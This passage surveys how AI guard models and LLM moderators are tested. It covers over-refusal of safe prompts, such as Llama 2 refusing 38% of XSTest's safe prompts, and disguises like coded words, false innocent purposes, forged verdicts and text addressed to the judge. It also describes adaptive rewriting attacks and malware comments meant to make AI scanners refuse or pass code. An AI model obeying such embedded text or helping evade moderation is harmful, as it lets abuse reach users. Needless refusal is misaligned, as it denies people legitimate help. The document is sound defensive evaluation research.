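XSTest applies the method to requests made to AI systems. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe request can resemble an unsafe one, including figures of speech, violent words with harmless targets, historical events, and private information about fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Each prompt is a single English sentence.

Röttger and colleagues originally used XSTest to count how often chatbots refused prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game, often after acknowledging that the question was about a game. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, but these included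 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details. A model can therefore have a low overall refusal rate and still often refuse one kind of user.

Researchers now run the same prompts through guard models and count flags instead of refusals. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard that writes the strongest innocent reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and then decides between them. This should suit harmless prompts that look harmful, and ARBITER's false-positive rate on XSTest is 4.8%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), by the same researchers, presents LR-Guard, which compares the two readings internally instead of writing them out. Its false-positive rate on XSTest is 4.0%.

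With 250 safe prompts, those rates correspond to 12 and 10 wrong flags. LR-Guard missed nine of the 200 unsafe prompts, and ARBITER missed six. XSTest can show that both guards are far better than a keyword filter, but it is too small to rank them.

### Counting suspicious words

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set for classifiers that detect prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The researchers compared known injection attempts with ordinary prompts to find words that are much more common in the attacks. They removed words picked out by mistake, then had language models write harmless sentences using the rest. They grouped the sentences by how many of these words each contains, which shows whether a classifier is more likely to flag a harmless sentence that has more of them.

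Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight guards on NotInject. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one suspicious word, 5.31% of those with two and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% with one word to 3.54% with three, and that of Ai2's WildGuard rose from 0.88% to 2.65%. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing. Each level has only 113 prompts, so WildGuard's increase is from 1 flag to 3, which could easily be chance. Granite's increase, from 2 flags to 12, is hard to attribute to chance.

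Lek and colleagues also tested when a guard starts to rate a prompt as unsafe. They revealed XSTest prompts to each guard a tenth at a time and recorded the score after every step. In guards that predict a verdict directly, the unsafe score often jumped from low to nearly certain when a single fragment appeared, such as a mention of credit card details. The score rose more gradually in LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A sudden jump can be correct, since one phrase can make a request harmful. But if the score is already near certainty halfway through a sentence, the rest of the sentence can do little to change the verdict.

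### The classifier that flags nothing

A classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect score on legitimate cases. SiftNinja came close to this on HateCheck, where it classified 86.6% of the non-hateful cases correctly but caught only 9% of the hateful ones. In the XSTest experiments, an early Mistral model fully refused only two of the 250 safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

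The same problem affects current guards. PHTest contains generated prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues tested guards on only the prompts that annotators had judged harmless, and compared the results with each guard's average F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and detection rate) on six sets that mix safe and unsafe material.

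| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma flags far fewer harmless prompts than the other classifiers, but it has by far the worst F1, so harmless prompts alone are not enough to rank them. Some differences in the table do reflect quality. WildGuard has nearly the same F1 as LLaDA-Guard but flags almost twice as many harmless prompts. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which probably explains part of its high rate of flagged harmless prompts.

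A classifier that flags nothing gets a perfect score on a test set that contains only legitimate content. The standard remedy is to pair each legitimate example with a similar abusive one. A tester can go further and give credit only when a classifier gets both members of a pair right. A classifier that flags everything or nothing then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

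*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both false positives and false negatives for 18 guard models, tested on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmless prompts came from real conversations in WildChat, and the harmful ones from an existing collection that includes disguised attacks. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, with a false-positive rate of 9.11% and a false-negative rate of 9.58%. Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma wrongly flagged far more than they missed, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed more than they wrongly flagged. *TRACE* also tested the guards on the reasoning that AI models write before they answer. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance there, wrongly flagging 15.77% of the safe reasoning and missing 13.65% of the unsafe.

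WildGuard's results are easy to reconcile because it wrongly flags few ordinary prompts but many harmless ones that look abusive. ShieldGemma's results are harder to reconcile because its two smaller versions flagged only 2.5% and 10.2% of the harmless prompts in PHTest but wrongly flagged many in TRACE, where the harmless prompts were ordinary conversation. The two teams may have run the model differently, for example with different instructions or a different threshold.

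TRACE also lacks the advantage of close pairs. Its harmless and harmful prompts come from different collections, so a guard might separate some of them by style rather than meaning.

### Whether the sets are too easy or have leaked

Cui and colleagues argued in 2024 that XSTest had become too simple, because strong models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts properly. Results from 2026 support this. LR-Guard flags 4.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 5.3% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, but 40.1% of those in AEGIS2.0, another standard safety set. Part of that gap may come from disagreement over what counts as safe. A model of the same design trained on AEGIS2.0 itself flagged 16.5% of that set's safe prompts, still about four times the 4.0% on XSTest.

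Alarming words still cause false positives in newer test sets. *SelfGuard* (2026) tests detectors that read images and text together, using 218 harmless image questions with dangerous-sounding wording added. The paper's own detector wrongly flagged 18% of these, the lowest rate of any detector compared.

Leakage is harder to establish. Anyone can download HateCheck, XSTest and OR-Bench, so developers may train on the cases deliberately or by accident. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers whose models fail a HateCheck test could add training examples that resemble it. That may improve the classifier, but it also makes a better score on the same test weaker evidence of general skill. None of these studies shows that a particular guard saw the test cases in training. A low false-positive rate on XSTest and a high one on another set could come from leakage, from training on similar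 prompts, or from harder cases in the other set. A tester could investigate by writing new prompts of XSTest's ten kinds and checking whether the false-positive rate rises.

OR-Bench is one response to both problems, because its makers can keep generating new prompts automatically. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a language model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five harmless requests that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and the process produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts serves as a check on models that accept everything. Across 32 chatbots, most of those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation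 of 0.89 between the two. Newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

Automatic labelling also introduces errors. Compared with expert labels, the three-model vote passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe and rejected 4% of safe ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,450 prompts. Chatbots are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one, so selecting the prompts that several models refused could concentrate these errors in the hard subset. Some apparent over-refusals there may be correct refusals.

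Selection can also make a test too easy. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) criticises an experiment in which researchers kept only the harmless images that the guard under test had already passed, and rewrote any prompt that set off a false alarm. They then reported a false-positive rate of at most 0.4%, but their procedure had made a low rate almost certain.

A prompt that is hard for chatbots may not be hard for a guard. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, compared with 1.4% of ordinary ones. JBShield, another detector, flagged none of the OR-Bench prompts, but the paper attributes this to more permissive rules rather than a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

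### Whether invented cases resemble real traffic

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) rewords plain instructions to sound alarming. One harmless request, for example, asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but a probe reading the model's activations flagged it at one of the two positions tested. The rewording isolates the effect of a single word because the underlying task stays the same. But hardly anyone would phrase the request that way, so the result is little evidence of how often real users will meet the error.

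Real false positives may also contain no alarming word. In one TRACE case, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products because it mistook a general overview for unqualified financial advice. Testing with single sentences that contain a suspicious verb would not uncover that mistake. HateCheck and XSTest also omit the surrounding conversation, which is often what makes a remark innocent.

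Invented cases are still an easy way to find a specific weakness. But to estimate how many users will be wrongly flagged, an operator also has to know how common look-alikes are. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of look-alikes and 0.02% of all other legitimate messages. If look-alikes make up 1% of legitimate traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.07%, and more than two thirds of the wrong flags are on look-alikes. If they make up 10%, as they might on a forum for security researchers or survivors of abuse, the overall rate is about 0.52%. The classifier's test-set score is the same in both cases, so each operator has to read a sample of its own traffic to find out how common look-alikes are.

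## Controlled tests with fixed sets of disguised abuse

To measure missed abuse, testers need abusive texts that pass for legitimate ones. They usually take abusive texts that a classifier already flags, disguise each one, and count how many it no longer flags. Each disguised copy carries the same message as the original, so any difference in the results should come from the disguise, not the topic.

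Readers must still be able to understand the disguised text, because a threat has no effect if nobody can decode it. The tester also has to know how often the classifier changes its verdict on identical text. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) resent identical requests to five LLM judges, and the judges changed 4.8% to 8.6% of their decisions. If 5% of such a judge's flags disappear when the text is disguised, the disguise may have had no effect.

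Disguises can be grouped by what they exploit. A writer can change the surface form of words, replace them with code words, claim an innocent purpose, address the classifier directly, or add features that the classifier has wrongly learned to associate with safety.

### Altered spelling and symbols

A language model learns what a common word means by seeing the same few tokens many times. Unusual characters split the word into tokens the model has rarely seen together, while a human reader recognises the word by its overall shape and may hardly notice the change. If this is why the disguise works, it should work less well for substitutions so common online that the model has learned them too.

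Chinese allows many uncommon substitutions because writers can pull its characters apart or replace their parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 980 posts in these ways and gave the original and altered versions to 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human annotators could still identify 99% of the altered characters. The disguise raised the models' miss rate on harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and their false-positive rate by 4.7 points. Altering only the words that decide the label hurt performance more than altering only the words around them.

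On the disguised text, the models got wrong 24.3% of the decisions they had got right on the original, but their overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. Many wrong answers must have become right, so the disguise seems mainly to have made the verdicts erratic rather than lenient. A warning in the prompt about altered characters barely helped. On text with symbols from other scripts, the models kept 77.6% of their correct decisions with the warning and 76.2% without it.

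Disguises affect some classifiers much less. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) presents a detector for harmful chat and tests it on 500 examples with several surface disguises, such as writing half of the main words in the Latin alphabet. The detector's F1 changed by about 0.01 or less, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a sample that size. The weakness that Wang and colleagues found is therefore probably not present in every language model.

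Translation and encoding had modest effects in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The six systems they compared flagged 8% to 14% fewer harmful requests when the requests were translated into Chinese. In their first attempt, the drop had appeared to be as large as 38% for some systems, but they then discovered that the model doing the translating had silently refused 43% of the requests. Once they had translated every request, the difference between the systems disappeared.

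### Coded words and implication

A code word is spelled correctly and has an ordinary meaning, so it doesn't look suspicious. Its hidden meaning depends on knowledge that the writer and the intended readers share. A model that has never encountered the code, or that is given the message without its context, will usually interpret the word in its ordinary sense because that is more likely.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, compared coded words with altered spelling. They disguised each of 20 false claims about COVID-19 using seven strategies at five strengths, producing 700 texts. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, then judged whether each text contained misinformation. Most of the models still caught most of the claims when the researchers used familiar character swaps or phonetic spellings. But replacing roughly two to four important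 words with code words was enough to hide half the claims.

This differs from the Chinese results, but the studies also tested different kinds of substitution. Fillies and colleagues used English substitutions that are common online, while Wang and colleagues created forms that models have rarely encountered.

Code words can also make a message harder for its intended readers to understand. Fillies and colleagues asked the models to reconstruct the original wording, and GPT-4o mini succeeded for only about 40% of texts with a single code word. Someone using code words to spread a false claim to the general public would lose part of the audience, but a closed group that has agreed on its vocabulary would not. The experiment tested models instead of human readers, so it cannot show how much of the audience would be lost, and it was based on only 20 sentences about one topic.

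*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models find coded language better when the prompt explains the kinds of code people use. The study used 2,000 real posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language, and sorted the codes into eleven kinds, including metaphor, emoji, wordplay and roundabout description. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 classified 79% to 82% of the posts correctly without the explanation and 83% to 84% with it. Some older, less complete lists of codes made the models perform worse than they did with no list.

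People also use coded language to discuss sex, self-harm or politics on platforms they expect to suppress such posts, and Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately left the writer's intention out of their scheme. An operator that treated every code as abuse would flag many of these people. A better list of codes won't help detect abuse that is only implied, such as the courteous message from the woman's ex, which contains no code.

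### An innocent purpose, true or false

An LLM-based classifier can use context to allow a message that quotes a threat, but attackers can exploit this by supplying false context. For example, a burglar can claim to be a locksmith's apprentice. If a real apprentice sends the same message, a classifier that reads only the message cannot treat the two senders differently.

A stated purpose is still evidence, but its value depends on how often honest and malicious users each give one. Suppose half of honest users explain why they are asking, and only one in ten malicious users does. Honest users are then five times as likely to give an explanation. If every malicious user learns to add one, malicious users become twice as likely to give it, and the explanation becomes evidence of malice even though honest users behave as before. An operator can't learn these proportions from a test set, and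 they may shift as soon as attackers discover what works. Evidence from outside the message, such as a verified profession or the account's history, is harder to fake.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Many of the prompts use business, research or personal circumstances as a disguise. About 1,300 prompts, including ordinary harmless questions, came from public collections, and Young wrote 145 new ones. (The study's breakdown by source adds up to 1,545, so at least one of the counts is wrong.) The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly by each of some of the models.

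| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Across all ten guards, 96.8% of verdicts on prompts with a business framing and 76.6% of verdicts on prompts with a research framing were wrong. Young recommends judging guards by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. The smaller Granite model ranks first by that measure, but it flagged only half of the harmful prompts and about a third of the harmless ones, and its accuracy on familiar prompts was too low to fall much further.

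### Why accuracy fell on the new prompts

Young suggests that the guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, which could inflate their scores on them. Young concedes that the results cannot prove this, and several other explanations would fit the same pattern. Leaked test cases could inflate scores on HateCheck or XSTest in the same way.

One possible reason for the lower accuracy on the new prompts is the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set contained several hundred harmless questions, while Young expected a refusal for 135 of the 145 new prompts, so a guard that passes nearly everything does much better on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts in the study, close to its 24.8% accuracy on the new prompts, so most of its apparent decline probably comes from the mix. The mix doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard,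 which caught 82% of all the harmful prompts.

The labels are also open to dispute. Young's examples of the new prompts include an apprentice asking how lockpicking works, someone asking which household chemicals not to mix, and a bereaved customer asking for a late refund. Many people would want a classifier to pass these. A guard trained to recognise violence, crime and hate should not be expected to flag a refund request, even a dishonest one. Young reports very close agreement among the annotators, but they may have agreed on a standard that the guards were never meant to apply. Some of the recorded misses are probably correct passes under the guards' own policies.

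Even with perfect labels, a fall in accuracy could have two causes. The new prompts were unpublished, and they were also subtler than many of the public ones, which often ask for something plainly forbidden. Testing new prompts as blunt as the public ones would help to separate the two effects, since subtlety could not explain a fall on those.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that a classifier's score can drop substantially on unfamiliar datasets even when no test prompts have leaked into its training data. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. When the training and test examples were different but came from the same datasets, as is usual, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. The area fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Across four models, the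 drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

The likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. Fomin trained another classifier that identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source of those prompts is enough to determine their label. The probe might classify an email as harmless because the harmless examples included a large archive of emails. Fomin does not claim to have proved that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing the ones he had identified from one probe made almost no difference. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

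The last family of disguise exploits shortcuts like these, since a writer can add the misleading feature on purpose. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that several guard models had learned from skewed training data to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

Given the doubts about the labels, 33.8% is a poor estimate of how often Qwen3Guard catches new attacks. The broader warning about scores on public prompts is better supported, because Fomin found a gap using different classifiers and existing datasets, without writing any prompts to fool the classifiers.

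### Text addressed to the classifier

An LLM judge reads the policy and the content as one stream of text, so a writer can address part of a message to the judge. That part might contain an instruction, a claim that a reviewer has already approved the content, or an imitation of the output of an earlier safety check. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge labels a text and then reads an annotator-style rebuttal in favour of the opposite label. The experiment includes rebuttals for clearing hateful texts and for condemning harmless ones.

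Li and colleagues compared how different designs respond to this kind of text and to claims of innocent purpose. They tested eight systems:

- five LLM judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the Chinese model GLM
- Llama Guard 3, a guard model
- Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks
- Jev, a judge from the company TypeSafe AI that writes no text

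A developer gives Jev a list of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a message asks for help breaking the law, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe AI acknowledges that hostile text can change these answers but has published no measurements of this effect.

The tests covered four tasks: screening requests to an AI assistant, detecting instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads, choosing the agent's next action, and detecting phishing emails. Each condition had 100 cases, except in a few smaller follow-up experiments. The researchers wrote 50 attack variants in 13 families. They gave every system the same attack text under the same policy, though not every system could perform every task. They counted an attack as successful only if the system passed a case that it had flagged without the attack.

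When the systems screened requests, direct instructions to the classifier and simple claims of a legitimate purpose, such as research or fiction, each removed at most 6% of any system's flags. Another sentence, placed before the original request, removed far more flags. It asked only for a general explanation of why someone might do the harmful thing, for a slide in a safety course.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags removed by the sentence | Phishing emails flagged |
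|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 9% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 54% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 25% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 28% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 15% | 81% |

Only the fourth column shows results under attack. The attack changed clearly fewer of Jev's verdicts on harmful requests than of the two GPT models', but the sample is too small to tell whether Jev differed from GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.1. Jev also wrongly flagged more harmless requests (27%) than any of the LLM judges. Those requests were written to resemble the harmful ones, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary users.

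The researchers did not adjust the systems to equal false-positive rates before attacking them. Jev's resistance may therefore come partly from a stricter setting, and an operator could make another judge stricter by lowering its threshold. Jev rates severity from 0 to 3, and under this policy a rating of at least 2 means a request is blocked instead of referred to a human reviewer. When the added sentence asked for an explanation but gave no purpose, Jev's average rating fell from 2.53 to 2.23, only slightly above that cutoff. Li and colleagues warn that a slightly stronger sentence or a slightly different threshold could remove Jev's advantage.

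### Whether the purpose mattered, and whether a pass is a mistake

The successful sentence gave a purpose, the safety course, and narrowed the request to an explanation of motives. Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The narrower request alone removed 32% to 57% of the LLM judges' flags. The purpose alone removed 0% to 6%. Only the combination had any effect on Jev. For the GLM judges, adding the purpose to the narrower request made the attack weaker, perhaps because calling something safety training marks the topic as dangerous.

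The version with the purpose alone also asked for the harmful request to appear in full detail, which could have cancelled out some of the purpose's benefit. But simple claims of research or fiction also had little effect, so the 56% result for GPT-6 Astra is mainly evidence about narrowing a request, not about excuses.

Li and colleagues point out that letting the combined message through may be correct. The message is a question about why someone might do something harmful, not how, and an answer that keeps to motives may do little damage. On their reading, the LLM judges rated the answer to that question, while Jev rated the harmful request quoted inside the message. The LLM judges were right to let the message through only if the assistant explains the motives without supplying the method. The researchers did not record the assistant's answers, so the attack success rate does not show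 which judges were right.

A pass may also be correct because the claimed purpose might be true, since people do prepare safety courses. If the pass depends only on the request being narrow, the operator can use a second classifier to check that the answer stays within the request's limits. But checking the answer does not help when the request is for the full method, because an honest teacher and an impostor would receive the same dangerous text.

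The sentence weakened Jev's decision on 19 of the 79 requests Jev had flagged, and seven of these passed. Jev's reported confidence was low for all seven, so a human reviewer would have seen them if the operator also sent uncertain verdicts to review.

### The reversal on phishing

Without an attack, Jev caught 62% of phishing emails, about the same as the GPT models and well below the GLM judges' 77% to 81%. All six rarely flagged legitimate emails. Forged verdicts attributed to earlier safety checks had removed none of Jev's flags on harmful requests, but on phishing one forgery removed 19% of its flags, another 24%, and the two together 29%. The combination removed 33% of GPT-6 Astra's flags, 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 11% of the GLM judges'. Jev had flagged only 62 emails before the attack, so the true share of its flags that the combination removes could plausibly be anywhere from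 18% to 40%.

Llama Guard 3 had the worst result. It caught 52% of phishing emails when no attack text was added, but missed 62% of those once a sentence presented the email as a training example. The same kind of sentence removed none of Jev's flags and raised the share of hidden instructions that Prompt Guard 2 caught from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on injections treats any comment about the input as a sign of attack. Specialised training therefore doesn't guarantee that a guard model will resist text written to influence it.

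Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference between the tasks. A harmful request often matches a written rule, but no single feature makes an email phishing, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. A forged verdict might have more influence on that kind of judgement. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one phishing task with one collection of English emails. In detecting hidden instructions, Jev and the LLM judges performed almost equally well without an attack, catching 95% to 98% with no wrong flags, while Llama Guard 3 caught only 30%.

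All these success rates apply to attacks that the researchers fixed in advance, and an attacker who revises each attempt may do better.

### When the classifier gives no verdict

Two of the guards that Young tested also sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it. An automatic check, which Young verified on a sample, found this in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% of those from the smaller Granite guard. In some cases the guard wrote the harmful material it was supposed to detect. Developers usually build guards by retraining a chatbot, and Young suspects that certain prompts bring back the original behaviour.

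Attackers have tried something similar outside the laboratory. The security company ESET found a script that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script, which has no effect when the script runs, contained a request of the kind that AI models refuse to answer, apparently to make an AI-based scanner refuse and stop before reaching the malicious code. ESET describes similar attempts in malicious software packages, including one with text telling any AI model to report the package as clean and another with enough repetitive filler to exceed the amount of text a model can read. These cases show that attackers expect AI systems to inspect their code, but ESET gives no evidence that any scanner was fooled.

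Whether a refusal lets malware through depends on how the software around the model handles it. If the operator treats a missing verdict as a pass, the attacker succeeds without persuading the model that the code is safe. If the operator blocks every file that gets no verdict, a harmless file containing alarming text may become a false positive. ESET recommends that a missing verdict trigger further checks by other tools or people.

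Testers must decide how to score invalid answers from a classifier. Wang and colleagues counted an invalid answer to a harmful post as a miss, but did not count one to a harmless post as a false positive. This scoring suits an operator who lets posts through when the classifier gives no valid answer. If the operator blocks those posts, the scoring would understate false positives and overstate misses.

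## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the classifier

A fixed set of disguised posts measures how many disguises a classifier misses on the first try. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of 100 disguised adverts for an illegal casino. The test records a miss rate of 5%, but the people behind the 95 blocked adverts can reword them and post again, and anyone who finds a version that gets through can reuse it. The damage then depends on how quickly people learn to find such versions, and neither a fixed set nor the formula for repeated tries measures that.

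*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against fixed collections of known attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences with near-zero reported rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break.

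### The test loop

An adaptive test automates trial and error. Each round has four steps:

1. An attacker, usually a language model, proposes a changed version of an abusive text.
2. The tester submits it to the classifier and records the verdict, along with any score or explanation.
3. A grader checks that the new version still carries the abusive meaning.
4. The attacker keeps the change if it helped, discards it if not, and uses the result to plan the next one.

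Without the third step, the attacker could win by removing the abuse, for example by rewriting an insult as a compliment, which the classifier would be right to pass.

An attacker who sees the classifier's score will usually need fewer tries than one who sees only the verdict. If a change lowers the score from 95 to 80, the first attacker knows it helped, even though the text is still blocked. The second can't tell the two versions apart.

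Nasr and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters against an attacker that could see each filter's verdicts and scores. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a filter could hardly have caught them without flagging many more legitimate texts. At least three of the four filters were small BERT-type models, so these figures are only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

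### EvoHarmBench

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran this loop against LLM-based moderators of online posts. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba, collected 5,002 posts that moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms had missed until users reported them. The posts fall into five categories: adverts that divert users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, insults, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant and how its writer had disguised it.

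Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises, each containing 5 to 25 posts. The attacker develops one rewriting strategy for a whole cluster, much as a spammer would want a method that works on more than one advert. In each round:

- a rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster
- the moderator under test gives a verdict and a short reason for each rewrite
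- a comparison model sees the original and the rewrite, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning can still be recovered
- a third model studies these results and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it improves the cluster's score

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp played all three roles other than moderator. After twelve rounds, a rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and its meaning was rated at least 3.

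Seven of the 13 moderators were leading general-purpose models used as LLM judges. Jian and colleagues also submitted the 5,002 posts to these seven once without rewriting them, using the same moderation prompts.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Attack success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
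| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

People had already disguised the original posts well enough to get past real platforms, so the middle column does not show how these models handle plain abuse. The loop added 42 percentage points to the miss rate, mostly in the early rounds. Insults were the hardest to get through, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud.

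The other six moderators were three small open models and a version of each with extra training. Attacks on these six succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The extra training used 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. With this training, the success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for another and from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. The training posts did not include the rewrites that had evaded the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of training on the attacks themselves.

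### How far the 80% figure can be trusted

Success depended a lot on which model rewrote the posts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions in about 79% of cases. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting with Qwen3-32B barely helped the attacker, and rewriting with GPT-5.5 was worse than leaving the posts unchanged. Changing the attacker also changed the model that checked whether the meaning was preserved, which may explain part of the difference. A more capable model that complied might do better than DeepSeek.

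The rewrites also worked on moderators they had not been developed against, though less well. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and submitted each set to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. Since these three moderators had missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, a little under half of the gain from rewriting carried over. An attacker could therefore develop rewrites against one model and post them on a platform that uses another.

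Human reviewers checked the comparison model's judgement of meaning on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They found harmful meaning in 228 of the 272 that the model had accepted and in 128 of the 166 that it had rejected. (The sampling plan allowed for only 260 in the first group, so at least one of these counts is wrong.) These results don't support Jian and colleagues' conclusion that their success rates are a conservative lower bound. They deliberately sampled equal numbers above and below the cut-off, but in the full results for the leading models, the accepted rewrites far outnumber all the others. If the error rates the reviewers found apply to those full results, the true average success rate for the leading models is between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the remaining rewrites passed moderation. The comparison model was also given the original post with each rewrite,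 which makes a disguise easier to decode than it would be for an ordinary reader.

The test covered only Chinese posts, and the moderators were general-purpose models with short prompts. A real platform can also use account history, user reports and human review. The prompts told the moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, which probably raised the miss rate both before and after rewriting. A stricter prompt might have lowered the attack success rate, but Jian and colleagues did not measure false positives, so it is unknown how many more legitimate posts it would have flagged.

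### What a success rate has to state

The result of an adaptive test depends on how many tries the attacker gets, what feedback they receive, what they know, and the false-positive rate at which the classifier runs.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the second generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded harmful. In an earlier study with roughly 50 tries per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model and most had scored below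 60%. The two experiments used different graders, but they suggest that much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may come from repeated tries.

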